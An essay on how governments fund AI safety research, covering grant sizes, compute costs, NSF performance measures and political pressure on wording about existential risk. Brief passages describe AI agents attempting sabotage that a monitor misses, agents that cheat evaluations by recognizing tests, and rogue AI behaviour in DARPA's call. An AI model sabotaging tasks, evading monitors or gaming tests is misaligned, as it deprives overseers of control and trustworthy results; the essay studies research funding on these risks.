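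The council did not assign these grants at random. The comparison overstates the already small effect of money if the council gave more to stronger researchers, and understates it if the council gave more to people with expensive experiments. Fortin and Currie thought the second problem was minor because the council expected most applicants to have normal research costs. The costs of AI safety projects vary far more, from theoretical work to training large models.

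*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers from the wider literature, found by searching two databases and following citations from 11 papers the reviewers already considered central. Twenty-eight were opinion pieces, editorials or similar. Nineteen tested whether larger grants led to better performance. In 17 of these, larger grants made no difference, led to worse performance, or brought smaller returns above some size. The other two found a benefit but did not check whether it tapered off.

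The funding level at which returns began to shrink varied widely. At one NIH institute, laboratories with more than about $250,000 to $300,000 gained only modestly from extra money, and output fell above about $750,000. At another, returns on basic research grants diminished only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) reported that earlier studies generally found that research groups need at least five to eight or so people to be effective, with no clear benefit from growing beyond that.

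Much of this literature comes from North American biomedicine, so it is a fair guide to that field but a poorer one to AI safety. Ten of the 24 papers that compared funding with performance used simple correlations, and most measured success by publications or citations. Aagaard and colleagues suspected that such measures undervalue novel work. If so, the measures may understate the benefits of spreading money.

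Citations per dollar can also favor the less useful safety project. Suppose one team shows that a popular method for detecting deception fails on larger AI models, and every major developer stops relying on it. A team that publishes ten papers on image classifiers could still earn more citations per dollar. Dividing the first team's money among several researchers might produce more papers but leave none of them with enough money to run the test on a large model.

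### What an award buys in AI safety

NSF's graduate fellowship, a rough guide to the cost of a doctoral student, pays a stipend of $37,000 a year and $16,000 toward tuition and fees. Grant Witness (2026) calculated a three-year cost per new fellow for 2025 that works out to $86,000 a year, though it may include money for earlier fellows. The table below assumes $90,000 a year for a student, including university overhead, and $250,000 for a research engineer. The engineer figure is illustrative, and a leading AI company may pay several times as much.

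| Award | Money per year | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Catalyst Grant | About US$70,000 | Most of one student |
| NSF safety program, smaller type at its limit | $267,000 | Two students, with $87,000 left over, or one engineer |
| NSF safety program, larger type at its limit | $375,000 | One engineer and one student, with $35,000 left over |
| AI Forge, at the limit in its first call | $1.5 million | Four engineers and four students, with $140,000 left over |

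The largest UK grant, £1 million, would fall between the last two rows if it lasted two years. The leftover money also has to cover the professor's time, travel and equipment.

Computing costs depend on the experiment. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Another rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. Together they give

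6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A model ten times as large therefore costs about a hundred times as much to train. Suppose a rented AI chip costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 4,100 chip-hours and costs about $12,000. Training one with 70 billion parameters costs about $1.2 million. A researcher who wants to know which of five training methods makes a model deceptive has to train five models, which costs about $61,000 at the smaller size or $6.1 million at the larger. Leading companies train on much more text than this rule implies, so copying their methods would cost even more.

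Studying a finished model is far cheaper. Running eight chips for four weeks would cost about $16,000 at the same price. Even the Canadian grant could therefore support a mathematical study or some tests on a model someone else has trained. The smaller NSF award could also pay for training experiments on small models, if its two students have the engineering skills. None of the NSF or Canadian awards could pay for the five large models.

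A cap on award size may influence a portfolio even if no official prefers conventional research. Researchers who know they will get at most $267,000 a year propose experiments they can afford, perhaps on a small robot or a small model, so officers don't see the more expensive ideas.

### When spreading works

The best argument for many small awards in AI safety is that nobody knows which approach will succeed. Fortin and Currie treated each grantee as an experiment, and more experiments mean more chances of a breakthrough. If each approach has an independent 5% chance of success, ten approaches have a 40% chance of producing at least one success and thirty have a 79% chance. The UK appears to have funded its 60 projects for this reason. They draw on fields from learning theory to cognitive science, because UK AISI believes alignment needs a multidisciplinary effort.

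Small grants also bring in newcomers, which matters in a field with few experienced researchers. When NIH began paying for more of its grants up front and made fewer awards overall, the share of early-career applicants who won a substantial grant fell from 29.8% in 2023 to 18.5% in 2025. A mathematician who has never worked on AI may be willing to try it for a year on a modest grant, and an officer may be willing to fund her, though few officers would give her $5 million.

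The argument is weaker if the approaches are likely to fail together. Thirty methods that work on today's models may all fail on more capable ones for the same reason, and then funding thirty is not much safer than funding five.

Making many modest awards fails completely when each is too small to pay for a useful experiment. Suppose an officer has $10 million, the cheapest informative experiment costs $2 million, and each experiment has a 5% chance of success. Twenty awards of $500,000 would pay for no experiments. Five awards of $2 million would pay for five, with a 23% chance of at least one success. A single award of $10 million would have a 5% chance, unless the extra money improved the experiment. In this example, the best award is the smallest one that can pay for the whole experiment. That amount could be $50,000 for a theorist and several million dollars for a team training large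 models, so a program that funds both needs a wide range of award sizes.

Agencies can make large awards when their leaders want them. In 2025, NSF was planning an initiative with "large, multi-year awards for selected teams". Agencies can also lower the minimum cost of an experiment by providing expensive resources for teams to share. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples of major resources that advance science. The UK fund and AI Forge already offer computing in addition to their grants. This helps most when computing is the main expense. A team would still need engineers to run the experiments, and at $250,000 a year one engineer would use up nearly all of NSF's smaller award.

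## What happens when programs must show countable results?

An officer who spreads a budget over twenty awards must account for twenty sets of results each year. Suppose the computer scientist who wants to study hidden abilities has won one of these awards. Every year she files a progress report through a government website, Research.gov. (According to PolicyRisk's *NSF Asks* (2026), NSF sought permission that February to keep using this system for three more years.) She can explain in several paragraphs what she found and why it matters, and her program officer reads them.

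She also deposits her papers and datasets in NSF's public repository. NSF counts the deposits and publishes the total in its annual performance report, which Congress requires. The total for fiscal year 2025 was 59,976 research products, up from 49,564 in 2021, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. Her paper adds one to this total, which leaves out her explanation.

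*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, an economics paper, remarks that program officers who have to document their impact often credit their grants directly with the resulting research, even though many scientists hold several grants at once. If three programs support the same laboratory, three officers can each report the same publication to their superiors. The remark is background to the paper's argument, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

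### The law behind the reports

The performance reports go back to the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. Susan Cozzens, a science policy scholar who had worked on planning and assessment at NSF, described the act's early years in *Are New Accountability Rules Bad for Science?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999). She wrote that before the act, officials who had to say how a program was doing cited the size of its budget.

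The act requires each agency to write a strategic plan covering at least five years, set targets for each fiscal year, and tell Congress whether it met them. An agency that wants to improve customer service might promise to answer a certain percentage of telephone calls within three minutes. A 2010 amendment added a yearly review of progress on every strategic objective.

Cozzens gave three reasons why this suits research badly. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so annual milestones favor short-term, predictable work. Discoveries usually draw on money from several sources, so an agency cannot match its own spending to them. And research has no numerical measure of quality. In other kinds of work, a manager can track several measures at once, and if the staff chase one of them, the damage shows up in another. An agency that counts papers has no second number that would reveal a fall in their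 quality. (This is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled.)

In the 1990s, several of NSF's draft plans included counts of publications and trained students, but senior managers thought these measures would encourage quantity over quality. NSF instead described acceptable and unacceptable results in words and asked outside experts to judge them. Managers at the Agricultural Research Service also rejected a plan that relied on publication counts. NASA was less cautious and set a goal of producing 4% of the "most important science stories" in the annual review by *Science News*.

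### What NSF measures now

The table compares some of NSF's recent objectives with the measures it chose for them. The first row comes from NSF's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* and the others from the report for 2025.

| Objective | Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the frontiers of research | Large construction projects on budget and on schedule | 50% | 100% |
| Enable groundbreaking research | Products deposited in the repository | 59,976 | None |
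| Develop the technical workforce | Trainees in three main programs | 9,839 | None |
| Build research capacity across regions | Share of research money going to EPSCoR states and territories | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| Run accountable operations | Average time from proposal to decision | 6.49 months | 6 months, from 2026 |

The construction figure is useful to anyone responsible for a telescope or a research ship, but it does not measure scientific discoveries. NSF has since dropped it as a performance goal.

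NSF has set no target for the count of research products, so it has not told its officers to raise it. But none of the 11 performance goals in its plan for 2027 concerns what the research finds. They cover matters such as hiring time, money from partners and the working hours of research facilities. The closest is a promise that in 2026 NSF will design a way to measure the outcomes of its spending, and in 2027 will try it on part of the portfolio.

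Officers can affect decision time more directly than any of the other measures. NSF has acknowledged that a review can be too short as well as too long, but an officer can miss the target only by being slow. The agency used to track the percentage of proposals decided within 182 days, with a recent target of 70%, and now tracks the average decision time.

Suppose an officer decides seven easy proposals in five months each and takes 12 months each on three that divide the reviewers. She meets the old target, but her average is 7.1 months, well above the new one. Under the old measure, once a proposal was late, waiting for another reviewer didn't affect her result. Now each extra month raises her average, and unconventional proposals seem the most likely to need the extra time.

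NSF applies the target to the whole agency and publishes no figures for individual officers, so officers may feel little of this pressure. Some delays are also beyond their control. NSF suggested that it missed its 2024 target partly because it did not settle its spending plan until August.

### Paying universities for papers

Much better evidence on the effects of counting comes from Australia. In 1995, the government added publication counts to the formula it used to divide some research money among universities. *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004) calculated that a unit of publication, roughly one journal article, earned a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002. An article in *Nature* earned no more than one in an obscure journal. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) noted that many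 universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, whose publications had earned it.

Butler sorted the journals in a large citation database into four groups by how often researchers cited their articles. She found that between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's articles rose by 28% in the most cited group of journals, 15% in the second and 55% in the third, and doubled in the least cited group. In the 1980s, their share had grown substantially only in the third group.

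She also tested other explanations. The formula did not cover hospitals, government agencies or the national research organization CSIRO, and none of them showed a similar turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before.

Butler's best-known claim was that the impact of Australian research had declined. Her 2003 paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that the country fell from sixth to tenth among 11 nations in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom repeated the analysis with longer data series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017). They rejected the claim and concluded that Australia had increased both its share of research output and the quality of its research.

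The timing weakens Butler's case, because the fall in rank came before the formula included publications. She replied that universities knew the change was coming and had already begun to respond, according to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019). She also denied that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor, which is reasonable but makes the growth in such papers weaker evidence that quality fell.

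The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose Australian universities started with 25 papers in each of the four groups and the numbers grew by Butler's percentages. They would end up with about 32 papers in the best journals and 29, 39 and 50 in the other three groups. The number of papers in the best journals would have risen, but their share of the total would have fallen from 25% to 21%.

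Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, report that Martin (2017) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *When social scientists disagree* and thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Gareev and Peker found some support for both sides in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions whose papers had more citation impact tended to publish more, but regions with a larger share of papers in top journals tended to publish less.

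The choice of measure seems to matter more than the decision to measure. Spain paid salary bonuses for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and its researchers published more in internationally indexed journals, as the government wanted. Norway also rewarded publications but gave more credit for those in better outlets. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations, cites a comparison that found no decline in impact in Norway.

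All of this evidence concerns universities and researchers. Program officers aren't paid per paper, and NSF's count has no target, so the effect on officers is probably weaker. The Australian evidence is relevant to officers mainly because it suggests how their grantees might respond. If an officer used the number of papers to decide who got a second grant, applicants would have the same incentive as the Australians.

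### Funding that tolerates failure

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied scientists whose funder gave them time to fail. At the time, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction and usually renewed them at least once. Scientists on standard NIH grants had to specify their aims in advance and faced shorter review cycles and harsher renewal decisions.

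They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. To make the comparison fair, they gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group and looked at how each group's output changed.

An HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by an estimated 39% and the number that ranked among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. This suggests that they were taking more risks, since scientists who had simply become better should have had fewer such papers.

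A funder that only counted papers would still have preferred HHMI's terms, but its count would have left out most of their benefit. Tolerating failure therefore need not reduce countable output over a career, though an officer who must report every September may not be able to wait that long.

HHMI's appointees also had generous funding, so tolerance of failure may not fully explain their results. HHMI may also have seen promise in them that the prizes and publication records did not reveal. The study does not show what officers would do if their own superiors were more forgiving. An evaluation of NSF's exploratory grants, which officers can award without outside review, provides more direct evidence on that question.

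### Two AI safety projects

Suppose two teams each receive $800,000 over three years (all numbers in this example are invented). Team A studies a monitor, an AI system that reads another system's written reasoning and flags any plan for sabotage. In earlier tests, the monitor caught 94 of 100 attempts. Team A tries it on AI agents trained differently, and it catches only 38. Team B works on a benchmark, a standard test of whether language models refuse harmful requests, and raises the best score from 81% to 88%.

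| Annual report | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Built agents for the tests | Published a first paper |
| Main result by the end | The monitor misses most sabotage by the new agents | The best score rises by seven points |
| Papers and datasets | One paper, one dataset | Three papers, one dataset |
| Students trained | Two | Two |
| Effect on others | Two companies stop relying on the monitor alone | Other researchers copy the training method |

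Team A adds two products to NSF's total and Team B adds four. But a company that trusted the earlier tests would have expected to miss six sabotage attempts in 100, when it would actually have missed 62 in 100 by agents like these. Team A can explain this in the section of its report on its effect on others, but no national total includes that section. Team A's program officer would also have had little to show after the first year.

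Team B's result is easier to report and may be just as valuable. If its method makes models refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, millions of people could benefit. But the team may have trained its model on questions very similar to those in the test, and the score alone would not show this.

Researchers sometimes reward negative results. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that they could wholly or partly defeat seven of nine recently published methods for protecting image classifiers from attack, and they won a best paper award at a leading machine-learning conference. Team A could get as much recognition for refuting a famous monitor, but it would get much less for refuting one that few people had heard of, even if a company was about to depend on it.

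An officer also has to distinguish Team A from a team that never managed to build its test agents. Both could report that "the method did not work", but only Team A has learned something about the monitor. An officer could not tell the two apart from a report that listed only successes and failures.

### Why programs need some measures

A program with no measures cannot show that it works, and outsiders will struggle to correct it. Officers guided only by their own judgment could keep funding their friends or a fashionable idea that had stopped producing anything. Even a crude number can reveal a problem. NSF decided 66% of proposals within 182 days in 2024 but only 55% in 2025, and without those figures applicants would know only that their own proposals had taken a long time.

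Cozzens defended the 1993 act on similar grounds. She argued that it left decisions about individual projects to technically competent people and gave agencies a reason to ask who benefited from their research. Researchers in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had complained about similar rules and then adapted to them. She wanted agencies to use as few indicators as possible and wanted Congress to stop developing output counts.

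But a bad measure can be hard to remove. In 1999, the Australian government proposed dropping publications from its funding formula because counting them had probably increased quantity and reduced quality. The universities objected, and the government withdrew the proposal. Butler found that more than half of them, particularly the smaller ones, got over 10% of their allocation from the main research fund through publications, and one got more than 40%. Yet Central Queensland University later complained that collecting and checking its list of publications cost more than the list brought in.

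### Judging a whole portfolio

Alternatively, outside experts could judge a program's projects together. Over three years, Team A, Team B and eight other teams might refute two methods, build one useful tool and have several disappointments. A committee could decide whether that was a good return on $8 million without requiring every project to succeed. Cozzens reported that agencies planned to evaluate whole portfolios because researchers who had to meet every goal individually would avoid risks.

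NSF already has a similar system, in which it convenes a Committee of Visitors for a given set of programs about every three years, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General. The committee examines three years of decisions on proposals and answers standard questions about how the program chose its awards and how they performed. Its members come from universities, industry, government and the public, and NSF says they meet for two or three days. NSF publishes their report with a written response. In fiscal year 2001, about 250 people served on these committees and reviewed 70 of some 220 programs, according to NSF.

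If a committee reviewing an AI safety program saw declined proposals, it could check whether officers had turned away good research on deception or loss of control. It could also ask companies and government testers whether any project had changed what they do. Both checks are much closer to the program's purpose than a count of papers.

Outside experts have weaknesses too. If most of the visitors study robots, they may think a portfolio of robot projects is well balanced. They also depend on what the agency shows them. A committee that judged all of NSF's work in 2006 relied partly on selected highlights, which NSF called "nuggets". Cozzens noted that analysts see little management value in success stories, because such stories don't help in choosing between programs.

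The role of NSF's Committees of Visitors may have shrunk. Under an older NSF page, *Committee of Visitors (COV)*, they were to judge both how proposals were handled and what the awards had achieved. NSF's current description mentions only program operations and decisions on proposals. The committees also used to report to permanent advisory committees, but NSF abolished 12 of those in April 2025, including the one for computing. NSF's *Advisory Committees* cites an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy.

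The National Science Board wanted NSF to adopt consistent outcome measures for both projects and portfolios. Even before the Trump administration dismissed them, the board's members could no longer see part of the portfolio because the White House budget office had told NSF's leaders not to share spending plans with them, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

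Even a strong committee of visitors might have come too late to help NSF's AI safety program, which accepted proposals in only two rounds, eight months apart. These committees work on a three-year cycle, so one could easily have reported after the last award, when its advice would have been useful only to the designers of a later program, such as AI Forge.

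## Do officials avoid the language of existential risk?

Outside experts who judge a program can read its proposals and reviews, but politicians usually see only a title, a short public abstract and a dollar amount. A program officer who worries about how an award will look to politicians can change a few words or, if more worried, decline the project. NSF's rules let the agency edit a project's title before making the award. Official documents seldom mention existential risk, but agencies could be funding research on it under another name.

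### How politics reaches an officer

One of Senator Proxmire's early Golden Fleece awards ridiculed the research of Ronald Hutchinson, a behavioral scientist who measured aggression in animals, partly by how monkeys clenched their jaws. NSF, NASA and the Navy had spent almost half a million dollars on his research over seven years. NASA and the Navy wanted to know how people would cope with long confinement in space or under the sea, but Proxmire's press release emphasized the monkeys.

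Proxmire's aide then telephoned the agencies. The aide testified that he had only discussed the research, but Hutchinson believed the calls were an attempt to end his funding. Hutchinson sued for defamation. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's protection for speech in Congress did not cover press releases and newsletters, and Proxmire settled for $10,000 and an apology. This outcome would have done little to reassure a program officer, who would still have had to take the aide's call.

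Congress can also restrict a subject by law. In March 2013, at the urging of Senator Tom Coburn, it barred NSF from funding political science unless its director certified that a project promoted national security or U.S. economic interests. Under this rule, a study of foreign elections had a better chance of funding if its author could describe it as security research. NSF canceled its next round of political science grants, and the restriction lapsed early in 2014.

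In April 2025, NSF began canceling existing grants, eventually more than 1,500. Its statement of priorities singled out diversity programs and misinformation. Earlier that year, according to the *Washington Post*, NSF staff had checked active grants against a list of words that included "bias", which machine-learning researchers use for an ordinary statistical error. Senator Ted Cruz had published his own list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that he considered ideological. ProPublica found that his list included a study of how mint plants evolve, apparently because the summary contained "diversify" and "female".

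None of these measures was about existential risk. In 2025, an American program officer had much more reason to worry about funding work on misinformation, such as the Canadian tool for detecting foreign interference, than work on AI systems that escape human control.

Politicians have questioned AI safety grants too, but on different grounds. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which then housed the US AI Safety Institute and was planning to fund outside research. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts, and they expected NIST to hold this research to the same standards as other federal science. A program officer who read the letter would have had a good reason to choose defensible projects, but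 the committee's leaders did not ask NIST to avoid any subject.

### Approval by political appointees

The August 2025 executive order requires political appointees or their designees to approve new grants. According to Scientific American's *Trump Order Gives Political Appointees Vast Powers over Research Grants*, appointees would have control from the first call for proposals to the final review, and agencies had to stop issuing new calls until they had a review process in place. An NSF employee who spoke anonymously said the order was "diminishing the role of programme officers and their autonomy" to judge science.

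An appointee's influence over a call for proposals is harder to trace than influence over single awards. An appointee who rejects a recommended grant leaves a file with good reviews and no award. If the appointee has a topic struck from a draft call, researchers never send proposals on it, so the program's records contain no such discrepancy.

On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) proposed to write appointee review of grants into federal regulations. The next president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but replacing a regulation normally takes a new proposal and another round of public comment. *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, reports that more than 40 agencies joined the proposal. Senior appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issued them, and each award would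 have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies would also gain more power to suspend or end grants.

Budget officials have defended the rule as a matter of accountability. They told Riddle (2026), in *The White House aims to give political appointees more power*, that peer review would remain and that the rule would ensure "taxpayer dollars are spent wisely". Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public money, and stating them openly is not goal displacement. Critics mainly object that appointees could override reviewers for reasons unrelated to science.

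The proposed federal grant rule is not in force. The administration wanted it by October, but it drew between at least 164,000 comments (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026) and almost half a million (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026), depending on the published count. In September, Congress barred the budget office from finalizing this rule, or any substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026.

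Several agencies began to adopt parts of the budget office's proposed grants rule anyway. Knott listed NASA, NSF, and the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development. NSF then removed the provisions of its draft guidance that rested solely on the proposal, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from a biologists' association that opposes the rule. Another appeal, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the pending funding bills would extend the ban. If the ban expires, the budget office can finish the rule, and opponents will probably sue.

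Appointees would not necessarily be hostile to AI safety research. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, so a program officer can cite a presidential priority when seeking to fund research on keeping AI under control. There seems to be no public record of an appointee approving or rejecting an AI safety award because of its subject.

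### Changing the words or changing the subject

The most useful evidence on how researchers react to a political attack comes from medicine. In 2003, critics in and around Congress attacked a group of NIH grants, many on sexual behavior or drug use, as a waste of taxpayers' money. NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), she reported that about half now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped entire research topics. About 10% said the controversy had made them more committed to the work.

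Kempner had to rely on the scientists' own accounts, and some of the scientists might have changed topics anyway. She also studied applicants, who have less to gain from pleasing politicians than agency officials do. Still, a quarter of the scientists is a lot to abandon a topic after an attack in which nobody lost a grant.

The vocabulary of climate research changed in a similar way. Rebecca Hersher of NPR reported in November 2017 that the number of NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or summary had dropped sharply that year. One ecologist told her that colleagues were increasingly writing "global change" or "extreme weather" instead. Counting only grants that used "climate change" would therefore have overestimated how much the research had changed.

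Whether a new title is enough to protect a project from political attack depends on who reads beyond the title. In another example with invented numbers, an officer values a project on loss of control at 1 and a conventional project at 0.5, and she counts a political attack as a loss of 4. If the title mentions loss of human control, the chance of an attack is 30%, so the project is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 to her. A blander title cuts the chance to 5%, which makes the project worth 0.8, more than the conventional one, so she changes the title and funds it.

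Suppose an appointee who dislikes the subject reads the whole proposal. The blander title then lowers the chance of an attack only to 20%, the project is worth 0.2, and the program officer funds the conventional one. With these numbers, she avoids the subject whenever the chance of an attack is above 12.5%. Closer political review could therefore lead officials to avoid certain research as well as certain words. If the appointee likes the subject, the same review would encourage the program officer to fund it.

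### Three calls for proposals

Officials at NSF, the UK's AI Security Institute and DARPA chose different words when they had to describe dangerous AI in public calls.

| | NSF (2023) | UK Alignment Project (2025) | AI Forge (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | "Extreme events" and "unsafe behavior" | AI actions that threaten "our collective security" | AI agents whose goals differ from the operator's |
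| The systems | Any system with a machine-learning component | Advanced AI, including models more powerful than today's | AI for national security, including more capable future systems |
| The reason to pay for research | AI is entering high-stakes settings such as health care and finance | AI that people cannot control could threaten global safety | Military users need AI they can rely on, and companies have little commercial reason to do the research |

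NSF described its program in engineering terms. The program description covers "tail-risks" (rare but very bad outcomes), "unknown unknowns" and unjustified confidence under unfamiliar conditions. It does not mention extinction, catastrophe or alignment. The description is broad enough to include both an AI that very competently pursues the wrong goal and a delivery robot that encounters snow for the first time.

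The officials who wrote NSF's solicitation probably knew the literature on larger risks. It opens by noting that AI systems are growing in size, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. This is very close to the opening of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, which proposed research on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. NSF's program description covers much of the first two. Its co-funder, Open Philanthropy, openly stated its interest in potential risks from advanced AI.

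Officials may have used respectable words to hide an awkward subject, but the first two areas also had established methods and plenty of American academics who could apply, while alignment had few of either. NSF also published its solicitation in February 2023, when an official who wrote about extinction would have had far fewer prominent people publicly sharing that concern than a few months later. On May 30, four days after the first proposals were due, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

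The British call is more direct. In it, UK AISI warned that people might be unable to understand or control future systems, and that this could endanger the whole world. It told applicants that small experiments already showed signs that advanced AI could actively undermine its intended objectives, and described the goal as AI that remains under human control "at every step".

British officials spoke the same way in public. In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that "misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The government also argued on commercial grounds that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. The call does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", but it centers on the possibility of powerful AI that nobody can control,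 which is the main worry of the people who use those words.

AI Forge is the hardest to classify because its reasons are military but its technical questions resemble those of alignment research. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's guide for university teams, begins with AI's entry into "warfighting functions" and presents the research as a way to secure American dominance in AI. Its section on control describes two ways an AI system can fail to do what people want. In goal misspecification, the training objective does not capture what they intended. In goal misgeneralization, the system behaves well during training but fails badly in a new situation.

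Applicants who propose sandboxes, sealed environments for running AI agents, have to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. DARPA gives the example of an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" and could cause physical or digital harm. Applicants may also work on evaluations that capable agents can't cheat by recognizing that they are being tested. The computer scientist who wants to study hidden abilities would fit in here more easily than in NSF's program.

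DARPA, the agency with the least apparent interest in existential risk, asked for some of the research that people worried about that risk want most. This is good evidence against the idea that American officials refuse to deal with the problem. It is weaker evidence about what they will pay for, because DARPA had listed no awards by October.

The military justification may also affect the research itself. In most of the guide, a well-controlled system is one that follows its operator's intent without slowing down the mission. A safety researcher might want an agent to stop whenever its monitor is unsure, while a military user may not accept the delay. DARPA acknowledges this conflict and invites designs that require advance approval only for high-stakes actions. The guide also offers little to someone worried about what the operator intends, and a team could do excellent work for AI Forge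 without addressing that problem.

### New names for the institutes

The word "safety" had gone out of favor with both governments by the time they issued the later two calls. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that hand-wringing about it would not win the future. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

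The British government said the institute would study the most serious risks, including the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said that the institute's work would not change. Five months later, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which was more explicit about loss of control than the other two calls. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which kept its name, was one of the partners.

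In Britain, a program on loss of control began after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The new name may even have helped, by separating the institute from arguments about offensive chatbot answers and giving ministers who care about national security a reason to take an interest in it.

The American change was sharper. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That phrase could narrow research more than the loss of the word "safety". Testers can demonstrate today that a model helps with a cyberattack, but not that a model nobody has built yet will escape human control, even if there are good reasons to expect it.

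A change in the institute's research agreement supports the same conclusion. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent a revised version to the outside organizations that worked with the institute. The revision removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills members were expected to contribute and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". "Responsible AI" and "AI fairness" have more to do with AI's current effects on people than with catastrophe. The administration seems to have objected mainly to what it considered a liberal program of content rules, which the term "AI safety" had come to cover along with research on loss of control.

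An officer could keep funding the research but stop using the word "safety". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, helped DARPA and NSF develop AI Forge, whose guide includes a request for work on future systems more capable than today's. The center's narrower mission therefore probably didn't rule out the whole subject, but it could still have discouraged particular projects that nobody outside the center knows about.

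### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. In research on AI risk, "superintelligence" usually means an AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Nick Bostrom popularized the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes such a system as the most likely source of an existential catastrophe.

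Trump's order gives "superintelligence" a much wider meaning. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it covers everything US law already defined as artificial intelligence. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set, such as a spam filter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Existing rules, contracts and grants were exempt.

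Agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. Yet Giella found "AI" four times on the department's page about its main initiative on the subject. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from one office had "AI" in their names.

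Other agencies adopted "super intelligence" more slowly or less exactly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reported that the Pentagon used the old terms to announce a project a day after the order, and that the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word. The National Institutes of Health posted banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. The new term had begun to appear in government solicitations, including a request for "SI-powered" surveillance of immigration detention centers.

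NSF's main page on artificial intelligence is now titled *Super Intelligence*. On it, the agency says it has invested in super intelligence research "since the early 1960s", when a computer filled a room and could barely play checkers. The National AI Research Institutes have kept their name, and a button labeled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

All this makes official wording a worse guide to what an agency is funding. Before the order, a federal solicitation on "superintelligence safety" would almost certainly have concerned catastrophic risk, but now it could be about self-driving cars. Someone who counted the term in federal documents from 2024 to 2027 would seem to find a dramatic increase in official attention to superintelligence, even if no program had changed.

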